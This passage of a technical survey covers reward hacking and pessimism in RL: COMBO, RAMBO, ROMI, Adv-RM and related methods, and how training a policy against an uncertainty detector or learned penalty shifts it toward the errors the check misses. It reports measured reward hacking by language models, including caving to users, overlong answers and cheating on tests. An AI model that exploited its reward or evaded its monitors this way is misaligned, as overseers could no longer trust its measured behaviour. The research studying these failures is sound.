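If ensembles share errors, another option is to keep the policy close to familiar behaviour before it trains against a learned reward. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, June 2026), a workshop preprint, claims that this makes later reward hacking worse.

Sahoo and colleagues first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model offline with DPO on general preference data, once with each of three values of β, which controls how close the policy stays to its reference. They then trained each of the three resulting policies online on school mathematics problems. The reward was the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, with no penalty for disagreement among them. They measured true performance as the share of problems the policy answered correctly.

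To measure hacking, they divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values and took the difference, which they call the Goodhart gap. They then added up the gap over the run, counting only the moments when it was positive:

| β in offline training | Total positive gap | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

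The proposed explanation is that conservative training narrows the range of answers a policy gives. Online training then has fewer ways to improve accuracy, so the policy exploits the reward models' errors sooner.

The evidence for this is weak. The preprint reports no repeated runs, and three values would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The same β also sets the strength of the KL penalty in the online phase, so the difference cannot be attributed to offline training. The measured variety of answers was almost identical in the three policies after offline training. During online training it rose slightly for the most conservative policy, whereas the explanation implies it should fall. The theory is also inconsistent, since variety falls as β rises according to the main text but rises according to the proof in the appendix.

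The Goodhart gap is also hard to interpret because it was negative for most of the training. By the formula, a negative gap means that accuracy had grown more than the proxy reward relative to their starting values, but Sahoo and colleagues describe it as the proxy overestimating performance. In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million. A policy that started with no correct answers would produce such a number, because the formula then divides by a tiny constant included only to avoid division by zero. With the usual value of that constant, a rise in accuracy from 0% to 36% gives a gap of about that size. The total in the table ignores negative gaps, so it could rank a policy that learned a lot as only slightly less affected by hacking than one that learned little.

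Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three values of β and one model family, and they call for at least five to eight values and several random seeds. A clearer test would also hold the online KL penalty constant and report plain accuracy alongside the proxy reward. So far, the preprint gives a reason to check whether a conservative starting policy is safer, but does not show that it is more dangerous.

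## COMBO and RAMBO: fitting pessimism to the states the policy visits

Most of the penalties described so far stay fixed while the policy trains, so the policy can keep changing until it reaches a region where the penalty is too low. The simplest way to update the penalty as the policy changes does not solve this, because it removes the penalty.

### The refitting trap

Exploration methods such as RND refit their novelty scores on every state the agent visits, so the bonus there fades. Otherwise, the agent would keep returning to the same place.

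When the novelty score is used as a penalty, the same refitting removes the protection. Suppose a familiar action is worth 3, and a simulator predicts 12 for an unfamiliar action that is really worth 0. A novelty penalty of 10 lowers the unfamiliar action's value to 2, so the policy prefers the familiar one but still samples the unfamiliar one occasionally. If one round of refitting halves the penalty, the unfamiliar action's value rises to 7 and the policy switches to it. Further rounds bring the value close to 12, and the prediction is never corrected because visits inside the simulator produce only more predictions. An explorer in the real environment would have received a reward of 0 on its first visit, so its estimate would have fallen along with its bonus.

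Ensembles can have the same problem. If three simulators predict values of 10, 12 and 14 for a visited state and then train on their average, they will all predict 12. Their disagreement disappears, but the error in their average does not change.

Refitting on visited states helps only if it adds information or caution. One way is to find out what really happens there, by running the action in the real environment or asking people to rate the answer. The other is to treat a visit as grounds for suspicion, and lower the estimate wherever the policy goes but the dataset does not. COMBO and RAMBO both take the cautious route, and neither estimates uncertainty. (Adversarial retraining of reward models applies a related idea to answers that fool the reward model.)

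### COMBO: lowering values along the rollouts

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, kept MOPO's simulators and short rollouts but replaced the reward penalty with an extra term in the Q-function's training. At each iteration, the Q-function minimizes

β × (average Q over rollouts − average Q over the dataset) + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

The first part of COMBO's loss lowers the values of states and actions that the current policy reaches in the simulator and raises the values of recorded ones. The second part is the ordinary Bellman error, averaged over a mixture of real and simulated steps in fractions f and 1 − f. Conservative Q-learning has a similar first part, but it lowers values only at recorded states.

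If the Q-function were a table with a separate entry for each state and action, setting the derivative to zero would give

Q(s, a) = target − β × (ρ − d) / (fd + (1 − f)ρ)

where ρ is how often the policy reaches this state and action in the simulator, and d is how often they occur in the dataset. The table shows the effect for f = 0.5 and β = 5.

| Frequency in rollouts (ρ) | Frequency in the dataset (d) | Change in value |
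|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | −5 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.02 | +10 |

When the policy moves into a new region, ρ rises there and the penalty appears. Repeated visits do not reduce the penalty because d stays at zero, which avoids the refitting trap.

However wrong the simulator is, though, the penalty can never exceed β/(1 − f) per step, which is 10 here. That is enough if the policy stays outside the data, since 10 per step adds up to 1,000 with γ = 0.99. But suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that a single unfamiliar action leads straight back to a familiar state worth 400, when the robot would really land in a state worth 100. The action is overestimated by 297, but only one step carries the penalty, so this is an outweighed penalty. With rewards between −1 and 1, cancelling the worst possible error on one such step would take a β of 99.

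### What COMBO's lower bound covers

The penalty, averaged over the policy's own rollouts, is never negative. Yu and colleagues use this to prove that, for a large enough β, the average learned value over the starting states is at most the average true value. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and a Q-function stored as a table. They acknowledge that the required β may be quite large.

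The bound does not hold at every state. The penalty is negative when averaged over the dataset instead of the rollouts, so COMBO overestimates the values of some recorded states and actions. Yu and colleagues count this as an advantage over conservative Q-learning, which underestimates the policy's value at every recorded state if sampling error is ignored. But a policy chooses actions by comparing their values within a state, and a bound on the average over starting states does not prevent the Q-function's estimate for an action in a given state from being too high.

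### COMBO's case against uncertainty estimates

Yu and colleagues tested how well MOPO's penalty, the largest predicted spread, matched the simulator's true error on MOPO's own two tasks, the jumping HalfCheetah and the four-legged robot that must run at an angle. They scaled both to between 0 and 1 and fitted a line predicting error from spread. The fit was poor on both tasks. They suggest this might be the main reason uncertainty-based methods do worse on these tasks.

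| Task | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, jumping (return) | 5,309 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 741 |
| Four-legged robot, 30 degrees (return) | 2,777 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,473 |
| Robot arm, closing a door (success rate) | 98.3% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

The MOPO experiments give a reason to doubt this explanation. On the jumping task, a penalty based on the simulator's true error did no better than MOPO's own, so even a perfect error estimate did not close the gap to COMBO. The test also covered only one uncertainty measure, which Lu and colleagues found to track the true error reasonably well on standard HalfCheetah and Hopper data. The spread may track the error poorly when the policy must go far beyond its data but fairly well when it stays closer.

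COMBO has the practical advantage of choosing β and f without real trials. It picked the setting with the lowest gap between the average value over rollouts and the average value over the dataset, which avoids Fu and colleagues' objection to tuning on real returns. However, this rule can detect overestimated values but not a setting that is too pessimistic.

### RAMBO: a simulator trained against the policy

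COMBO changes the values and leaves the simulator alone. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, instead change the simulator, so that it predicts bad outcomes wherever the data allow it. They treat offline learning as a game between two players:

maximize over policies π: the minimum, over simulators T in M, of the value of π in T

M contains every simulator that stays close to the one fitted to the data. The squared total variation distance between the two simulators' predictions, averaged over the dataset, must not exceed a fixed limit. Outside the dataset, a simulator in M may predict anything.

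Rigter and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the recorded actions lie between −0.3 and 0.3, and 0.3 is the best. An ordinary simulator extrapolated that an action near 1 would be even better, and the policy chose it. After 15 rounds of RAMBO, the simulator still matched the data but predicted poor outcomes for all actions outside that range, and the policy chose 0.3.

Finding the exact worst simulator is impractical, so the algorithm approximates it:

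1. Fit seven simulators to the data and keep the best five.
2. Generate rollouts of two or five steps with the current policy.
3. Update the policy and Q-functions 1,000 times on equal parts of real and simulated steps.
4. Update the simulators 1,000 times to reduce w × (value of the policy) − (average log-probability of the recorded transitions).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 rounds.

The weight w sets how strongly the simulator is trained to lower the policy's value. The update in step 4 draws a next state s′ and reward r from the simulator and compares r + γV(s′) with Q(s, a). Suppose γ is 0.99, Q(s, a) is 400 and the reward is 4. A next state worth 410 gives 409.9, which is above 400, so the update makes that outcome less likely. A next state worth 380 gives 380.2, so the update makes it more likely.

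### Benchmark scores

Rigter and colleagues compared the methods on the later version of the D4RL datasets, taking most of the other methods' scores from earlier papers. The table gives average scores for three datasets of each type, for all twelve running datasets, and for six AntMaze datasets.

| Method | Random | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | All running | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
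| RAMBO | 24.4 | 85.8 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 68.9 | 11.2 |
| COMBO | 21.2 | 74.9 | 61.4 | 99.1 | 64.1 | 22.9 |
| MOReL | 38.8 | 71.8 | 61.2 | 85.9 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| MOPO | 14.6 | 39.1 | 58.9 | 25.2 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 9.6 | 66.5 | 77.4 | 102.3 | 64.0 | 50.6 |

MOReL, which uses an uncertainty cutoff, beat both COMBO and RAMBO on random data, and it beat RAMBO on medium-expert data. COMBO and RAMBO both did poorly on AntMaze compared with conservative Q-learning, which uses no simulator. RAMBO's average on the running datasets fell from 68.9 to 65.5 when Rigter and colleagues chose its settings without real trials, based on how low and stable the Q-values were.

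They also found that COMBO's early pessimism can keep the policy from reaching the best actions. In a one-step task with four separate clusters of recorded actions, COMBO quickly lowered the values of all actions between the clusters. The policy could then get stuck at a cluster worth 1.25 when the best was worth 1.5. RAMBO starts optimistic and becomes pessimistic gradually, so its policy got stuck less often. It averaged 1.49 over 20 runs, compared with 1.41 for COMBO.

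### How much the adversarial training adds

Rigter and colleagues retrained their policies with w = 0 and otherwise the same settings. The average score fell from 68.9 to 57.9 on the running datasets and from 11.2 to 7.6 on AntMaze. This comparison favors adversarial training, because RAMBO's reported score on each dataset is the best of three settings, chosen by real return. One of those settings was w = 0, which was the best of the three on four of the twelve running datasets.

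Their full results allow a fairer comparison with rollouts of five steps throughout. Each robot's score is an average over its four datasets.

| Robot | w = 0 | w = 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 44.2 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 68.3 | 69.6 |
| Walker2d | 58.6 | 42.7 |
| All | 57.0 | 61.7 |

Adversarial training helped a lot on Hopper, made almost no difference on HalfCheetah and seems to have hurt on Walker2d, although scores there varied widely between runs. Rigter and colleagues suggest studying which tasks need no pessimism.

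The adversary also did not stop the Q-values from diverging on two of the running datasets, with two-step rollouts and w = 0.0003.

### When the simulator overdoes it

RAMBO's adversarial weight of 0.0003 is tiny, and Rigter and colleagues reported that larger values could make training unstable and the Q-values extremely negative. In *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of weights on the HalfCheetah medium-expert data. Weights of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005 gave about the same Q-values, so the adversary barely affected them at its published setting. At 0.05 and 0.1, the Q-values fell without limit, and at 0.1 the gradient of the adversarial term also exploded and training collapsed. RAMBO went from almost no effect at 0.005 to diverging Q-values at 0.05, and none of the weights tested gave a useful level of pessimism.

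Qiao and colleagues give two reasons. A fixed weight is a crude substitute for the limit on how far the simulator may move from the data. The update also pushes the simulator toward states where the value drops sharply, and outside the data nothing limits how low the values can go.

The selection argument also applies to the adversary. The simulator searches for next states with low Q-values, but the Q-function is a learned network with little data on unusual states, so some of the lowest values will be underestimates. The Q-function then trains on transitions into these states and passes the low values back to earlier ones, which lets the simulator find even lower values.

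### A limit on pessimism

Qiao and colleagues' method, ROMI, limits how bad a predicted outcome should be. For each recorded next state, it samples ten or more states within a distance ξ and finds the lowest value among them. The simulator should then predict a next state with about that value. If the recorded state has a value of 400 and the sampled states have values between 370 and 430, the target is 370. A larger ξ makes the simulator more pessimistic, but the values near recorded states limit how much.

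A simulator trained only to match values could predict physically absurd states that happen to have the right value. ROMI therefore still fits the simulator to the recorded transitions, but gives each transition a weight between 0.5 and 2. A second network learns weights that bring the predicted values closer to their targets.

On the same HalfCheetah data, Qiao and colleagues varied ξ from 0.01 to 10. The Q-values fell steadily as ξ rose, and training never collapsed. They then reran several methods for a million steps each:

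| Method | D4RL average, 12 datasets | NeoRL average, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 59.1 | 51.8 |
| MOPO | 64.1 | 28.7 |
| RAMBO | 67.0 | 42.5 |
| MOBILE | 71.5 | 50.7 |
| Count-MORL | 77.3 | not tested |
| ROMI | 79.5 | 52.5 |

Two methods that use uncertainty penalties, MOBILE and Count-MORL, beat RAMBO on D4RL, so dropping the uncertainty estimate is not an advantage in itself. ROMI's lead over MOBILE may partly reflect the short training, since MOBILE's developers trained it for three million steps and other papers list its average as 80.0. Qiao and colleagues also chose ξ for each dataset by its real score. They chose 0.01, the least pessimistic value they tried, on all four D4RL Walker2d datasets, while Hopper needed 0.1 or 1. Similarly, pessimism helped RAMBO on Hopper but not on Walker2d.

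The theory behind ROMI is weaker than its results. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, one simulator's predictions must move to match another's. Qiao and colleagues state that the worst simulator within a distance ξ gives the same value as the worst state within ξ of each prediction. This holds if ξ limits the longest move, but not in general if it limits the average move. Suppose the fitted simulator always predicts position 0, every position closer than 10 is worth 0, and position 10 is worth −100. A simulator that predicts position 10 a tenth of the time and position 0 otherwise is at a distance of 1, and its average value is −10. But the worst position within 1 of position 0 is worth 0. ROMI can therefore be less pessimistic than the game it is meant to solve.

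They also prove a limit on how much ROMI can overestimate values, but the "true" values in the proof come from the simulator fitted to the data, not from the real dynamics. If that simulator predicts that a falling robot keeps running, the limit does not rule out the resulting overestimate.

### What happens after each update

In the exact game behind RAMBO, the policy cannot gain from new errors. If M contains the real dynamics, every policy's minimum value over M is at most its real value, including for the policy that training selects. By a theorem that Rigter and colleagues take from earlier work, the policy that solves the game is nearly as good as any policy whose states and actions the dataset covers. The theorem assumes that the family of possible simulators includes the real dynamics and that the game can be solved exactly.

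The algorithm does not guarantee this. The policy trains for 1,000 updates against a simulator that has adapted only to the previous version of the policy, and any errors it finds in that time enter the Q-function. The simulator is then updated, but only on steps that appear in its sampled rollouts. At the published weight, this adjustment is so weak that short rollouts and the real data in half of each batch may do more than adversarial training to keep the policy near the data.

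COMBO has the same delay, and its penalty may also fade once the policy leaves a region. New rollouts no longer go there, so the values stay low only if the network retains the effect of earlier training. If it doesn't, the policy could in principle return to an old error. ROMI trains its simulator only on recorded transitions, so the simulator doesn't have to keep adapting to the policy, but its pessimism in unfamiliar states then depends on how the network extrapolates, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge.

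A researcher could check whether the pessimism keeps up with the policy by running the replay test suggested for RND after every round. Final benchmark scores can't show this. If the Q-function's estimate jumps above the real return after each policy update and falls back after each correction, the policy is still finding new errors, and the quality of the final policy depends partly on when training stops.

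## Adv-RM: retraining a reward model on the answers that fool it

Adv-RM searches for particular answers that a reward model overrates and adds them to that model's training data. COMBO and RAMBO instead lower values wherever the policy leaves the data, whether or not the estimates there are wrong. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a second language model, the adversary, to write the overrated answers. They use disagreement between reward models to find mistakes, whereas the ensemble methods use it as a penalty.

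### The adversary's reward and the filter

The method needs two reward models, the target R₁ and a second model R₂. Bukharin and colleagues scale both so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each prompt x, the threshold T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to answers from the initial policy, the language model before reinforcement learning. The adversary's reward for an answer y is

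- R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x)
- R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

where λ is 8, 10 or 12 and C is a constant large enough to make missing the threshold unattractive. (The appendix gives C as −25, but the formula only works if C is positive.)

Plain disagreement would work less well, because two models can give an answer different scores that are both high. A large λ gives the most weight to a low score from R₂.

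After training the adversary, Bukharin and colleagues filter its answers. For each answer, they compute U = R₁ − λR₂ and its z-score, the number of standard deviations by which U exceeds its average over the initial policy's answers. They keep the answer if R₁ is above the threshold and the z-score is above 1.96. If U were normally distributed, only 2.5% of the initial policy's answers would have a z-score that high.

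The table applies these rules to five invented answers, with λ = 10, C = 25 and a threshold of 0. U has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 on ordinary answers.

| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | Adversary's reward | Kept as a bad example? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text with gibberish in the middle | 1 | −2.5 | 26 | yes |
| Good answer in an unusual style that R₂ underrates | 1 | −2.5 | 26 | yes |
| Good answer that both models like | 4 | 1 | −6 | no |
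| Poor answer, written as a list, that both models overrate | 2 | 2 | −18 | no |
| Poor answer that both models dislike | −1 | −3 | −26 | no |

The filter treats the gibberish and the good unusual answer alike because it cannot identify which of the two reward models is wrong. It also drops the overrated list.

Bukharin and colleagues also tested how well uncertainty tracks quality, which they measured with a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had. The correlation between uncertainty and gold score was −0.05 on the initial policy's answers and −0.70 on the adversary's. They conclude that uncertainty is useful for finding bad examples but adds noise when used as a penalty during training. However, the adversary searched for answers that R₂ scores low, so the −0.70 may not hold for the answers an ordinary policy reaches.

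### Retraining and its cost

Each adversarial answer becomes the rejected half of a new preference pair. The preferred half is an answer from the initial policy that R₁ scores above that policy's average. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and then attack the new model. They stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, and they suspect this is because the adversary's answers are not very diverse.

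Ordinary RLHF took 224 hours on A100 GPUs, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Adv-RM with two rounds took 672 hours. Each round therefore added 224 hours, which matches the time needed to train one adversary (192) and one new reward model (32).

### How often the attack succeeded

In the simulated setting, the gold model was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. R₁ and R₂ were 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in the order of their training data. Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeded if R₁ scored the answer above the initial policy's average while the gold score was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The adversary succeeded on 93% of training prompts and 100% of test prompts, compared with 3% and 1% for a policy trained for three times the best number of steps. Replacing words with synonyms never succeeded. The adversary's success rate on training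 prompts fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and 0% without the threshold.

The team then attacked three leading public reward models. Here an attack succeeded if the target scored the adversary's answer higher but a judge preferred the other one. Four people compared 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced which answer. Two language models judged answers to 128 prompts and had to pick the same answer when the order was swapped.

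| Target reward model | Synonym swaps, human judges | Over-trained policy, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model carried over weakly to other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

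### Longer training before quality falls

The test that matters for RLHF is how long a policy can train on the new reward model before it gets worse. Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies with real preference data and compared five kinds of reward:

- a single ordinary reward model
- the mean score of an ensemble
- the ensemble's mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation
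- RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to unrelated prompts
- Adv-RM

The Adv-RM policy stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as the policy trained on a single ordinary reward model, which peaked after about 80 steps. Its training was also the most stable of the five. RRM came closest, and the two methods could be combined. In the simulated setting, Adv-RM matched or beat every baseline on gold score. Its best score was only slightly higher, and its main benefit was that quality did not fall afterwards. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed (84.0% against 83.3%), so it would not have revealed the difference.

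Three language models judged the policies trained on real data: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model. The attack results are a reason for caution about the last two. Attacks on the Nemotron model fooled it, and Llama 405B recognized only 24% of those attacks as worse, while people recognized 83%. The policies never trained against these judges, so they had less opportunity to exploit the judges' errors, but a judge can still miss a decline in quality.

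### Errors that both reward models share

The adversary is not rewarded for finding errors that both reward models make. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their conclusion, but their experiments don't measure how many such errors remain. The attack's failure after two rounds shows only that the adversary can no longer find answers on which the models disagree.

The policy results are better evidence because the gold model does not depend on R₂. In the simulated setting, the gold score hardly fell, so shared errors did little damage in those runs. But the gold model also labelled the training data, so, as with the simulated-label ensembles, its scores cannot reveal any bias it passed on through those labels.

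The adversary may also find different errors from those ordinary policies exploit. Bukharin and colleagues noticed that over-trained policies in the simulated setting often wrote good answers with quirks such as excessive formatting, similar to the lists that every ensemble member overrated in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The adversary's gibberish and repeated prompts are much more extreme.

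Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used Adv-RM as a baseline for their own method, ARA, in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They tested three language models on three kinds of exploitation: giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, writing overlong answers, and cheating on programming tests. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B; lower numbers are better.

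| Training method | Gives in to the user | Answer length (tokens) | Cheats on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO, one reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO, mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on ARA's exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM beat the ensemble in all nine combinations of model and task, though sometimes by very little. It still left a lot of exploitation, which Beigi and colleagues attribute to biases that both reward models learned from the same data. They did not measure whether the models agreed on these answers, so the explanation is untested, but the fifth row is consistent with it. The exploits in that row came from an adversary that attacked a single reward model, and retraining on them reduced exploitation more than Adv-RM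 did on all nine measures. It also lowered helpfulness slightly (70.4 against 72.8 for this model).

ARA trains a detector alongside its adversary. The detector reads the reward model's internal features and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. The policy then trains on the reward multiplied by this probability raised to the power 2 or 3. With a power of 2, a reward of 8 becomes 6.5 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.3 at 0.2. Beigi and colleagues contrast this with retraining, which they call a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. But their detector also stays fixed while the policy trains, so it is another learned penalty whose errors a policy could exploit. They argue that training against an adversary has made the detector robust enough.

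### When a good answer gets a bad label

Adv-RM uses no human labels for its new pairs and instead treats every answer that passes the filter as worse than an ordinary one. This was nearly always right in the simulated setting, where the gold model ranked 99% of the adversary's answers on training prompts below the ordinary ones. Human judges found that 17% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model and 21% of those on the largest model were not worse than the ordinary answer. If the same held for the retraining data, about 200 of every 1,000 new pairs would be wrong or meaningless.

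When R₂ underrates a good answer, retraining on the wrong label makes the target underrate it too. Later rounds can't find the error because the two models no longer disagree about it. Refitting a novelty penalty similarly removes the signal without correcting the prediction. Since the preferred answer always comes from the initial policy, wrong labels also push the reward model toward that policy's style.

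Beigi and colleagues had the same concern and kept an adversary's answer as a bad example only if it scored higher than the answer people preferred and its features differed from the rejected answer's in a different direction than the preferred answer's did. Without this filter, cheating on tests rose from 18.4% to 27.9%.

REFORM (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*) looks for good answers that score too low as well as bad ones that score too high. It finds the first kind with a policy trained to write preferred answers, choosing at each step the likely next token that most lowers the reward. It finds the second kind with a policy trained on reversed preferences, choosing the likely next token that most raises the reward. It labels each answer good or bad according to which policy wrote it, so it needs no second reward model. However, both policies learned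 from the same human choices and can share the biases in those choices.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to 5% of the training pairs. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. The version published in July 2026 reports that robustness to changes such as added length and misspellings improved by 35% to 45% on average. They tested models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and used automatic labels to save money. They suggest that people could label the answers the search finds.

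Human labels would remove most of the wrong pairs. At five minutes per comparison, 1,000 pairs would take about 83 hours of work per round. An earlier proposal of this kind uses an adversary to look for answers where people and the reward model disagree, but Bukharin and colleagues consider it too expensive and difficult. People could also label answers that every reward model scores highly and the initial policy rarely writes, because errors shared by the reward models would appear there. This only works if the labellers do not make the same mistakes as the people who supplied the original preferences.

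Labels are easier to get for some tasks. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a reward model to check individual steps of reasoning. A generator turns correct steps into subtly wrong ones, and both models' rewards depend on whether the step is actually valid.

### New exploits after retraining

A reward model that resists one attack may still fail against another. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model against several attacks, then tested it by editing rejected answers for up to 512 rounds to make them outscore the preferred ones. Crude edits such as swapped letters succeeded 63% of the time, down from 93%. Word swaps proposed by a language model still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, although they needed more edits. Policies trained on 8-billion-parameter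 reward models hardened in the same way did slightly better, winning 46.5% of comparisons and losing 42.5% at the weaker of two KL penalties, with a language model as judge. Tamber and colleagues note that nobody had tested Adv-RM against standard attacks like these.

*HARVE* (June 2026) edits a reward model without retraining it. It uses a small set of matched good and exploiting answers to find the feature directions associated with exploitation, then removes those directions from the model's final weights. For example, if the weights are (2, 1) and exploitation lies along the second feature, they become (2, 0). The preprint reports better robustness than fine-tuning across eight reward models. The method can only remove directions it finds in those examples.

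The clearest evidence that new exploits replace old ones comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, an October 2026 preprint by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The reward rose throughout training, but the score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none.

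They then built about 15,000 new pairs from these exploits and added them to the original 30,000. The retrained reward model was as accurate as before on test pairs (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained a policy on it, MindEval again rose and then fell while the reward kept growing, and most of the exploits were new. Adv-RM might work better because it runs two rounds and gets its rejected answers from an adversary, while this team ran one round and got them from ordinary training. But the team added about 15 times as many new pairs as Adv-RM adds per round.

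*Cooper* (2025) retrains the reward model during policy training on mathematics problems instead of waiting for the next round. With a fixed reward model, accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120 while the reward jumped to nearly 1. With *Cooper*, accuracy ended at 58.05%, so the method again helped mainly by avoiding the collapse.

Baldo and colleagues keep the reward model fixed and update a list of penalties instead. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and describes a habit that the reward model seems to score highly. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5 points. Late in training, the average MindEval score was 3.84 with this method and 3.39 without it, and the average score on a creative-writing benchmark was 60.8 with it and 56.0 without it. The method can penalize a habit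 only after it appears in several answers, and the smaller model's judgments are another learned score that the policy trains against.

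## Uncertainty as a training penalty and as a runtime trigger for asking for help

Most of the remedies so far, including the growing list of penalties that Baldo and colleagues used, change the score that a policy trains on. Another option is to use the uncertainty score only while the system runs, not during training. Both approaches can use the same network output as the score, but they differ in how hard the system searches for errors in it.

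### One score, three uses

Take a driving system with a learned simulator and a score u that rises where the simulator's predictions become unreliable. Its engineers can use u in three ways:

- A training penalty lowers the simulated rewards, as in MOPO, and thousands of updates adjust the policy to the result.
- A planner tries out action sequences in the simulator at each moment of the drive, cuts short those where u gets too high, and carries out the first action of the best plan.
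- A runtime trigger leaves the choice of action entirely to the policy. If u exceeds a threshold, a human or a fallback controller takes over.

| | Training penalty | Planner | Runtime trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that can exploit errors in u | long, during training | short, repeated at each step | none |
| Effect on the policy | learns to avoid high u | none | none |
| Cost while driving | none | computing time | someone able to take over |

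A planner can also select an action because u is wrongly low for it, but the planner replans at the next step and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. When u is used only as a runtime trigger for asking for help, the policy encounters these errors only by accident.

### A detector that misses 1% of dangerous states

Suppose a detector misses 1% of dangerous states in a held-out test, and a policy never trained against it enters such a state in 2% of episodes. Out of 10,000 episodes, 200 include a dangerous state. The detector misses 2 of those, or 0.02% of all episodes.

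Suppose the policy is now trained with a penalty for every flag. If some dangerous states increase its reward, perhaps because cutting in front of another car saves time, training removes the shortcuts that the detector flags and keeps those it misses. If the policy still enters dangerous states in 2% of episodes, but only ones the detector misses, 200 of the 10,000 episodes go wrong unnoticed. The rate could also exceed 2%, since the policy could take a missed shortcut in every episode. The detector would still miss only 1% of dangerous states on the original test set.

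This happens because a miss rate depends on the policy as well as the detector. Let p(s) be the share of a policy's dangerous states that are s, and let m(s) be 1 if the detector misses s and 0 otherwise. Then

miss rate = Σ p(s) m(s)

The held-out test estimates this sum for the policy that produced the test data. If a new policy makes each dangerous state at most β times as common within this mix, its miss rate is at most β × 1%. Training against the detector puts no limit on β and favours the states where m(s) = 1.

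Retraining the policy for another purpose, such as driving faster, also changes p(s). The miss rate could rise or fall, so the 0.02% needs checking again, but training does not systematically push the rate upward.

### Why error guarantees assume a fixed policy

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses held-out data to guarantee an error rate, even if the underlying network is poor. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao et al., 2021) applies it to warning systems for drivers and for robot grasping. The method guarantees that less than a fraction ε of unsafe situations occur without an alert, using as few as 1/ε data points.

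The simplest version of the guarantee uses the detector's scores from 99 dangerous situations and raises an alarm whenever a new score is at least as high as the lowest of them. If a new dangerous situation comes from the same source as those 99, each of the 100 scores is equally likely to be the lowest, so the new one has a 1% chance of falling below the threshold. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that a warning system for a quadcopter controller, fitted on 25 unsafe trajectories, met its guaranteed error rate on 500 test trajectories. With 25 examples, the lowest error rate the simple version could guarantee is 1 in 26, or 3.8%.

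The step "equally likely" requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally probable. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) states that the method's validity relies on this and develops weighted versions that lose less accuracy when the data drift. Training a policy to lower the detector's score breaks exchangeability severely. The 99 old scores come from the old policy, while the new score comes from a policy selected for low scores, so the new score may be the lowest far more than 1% of the time.

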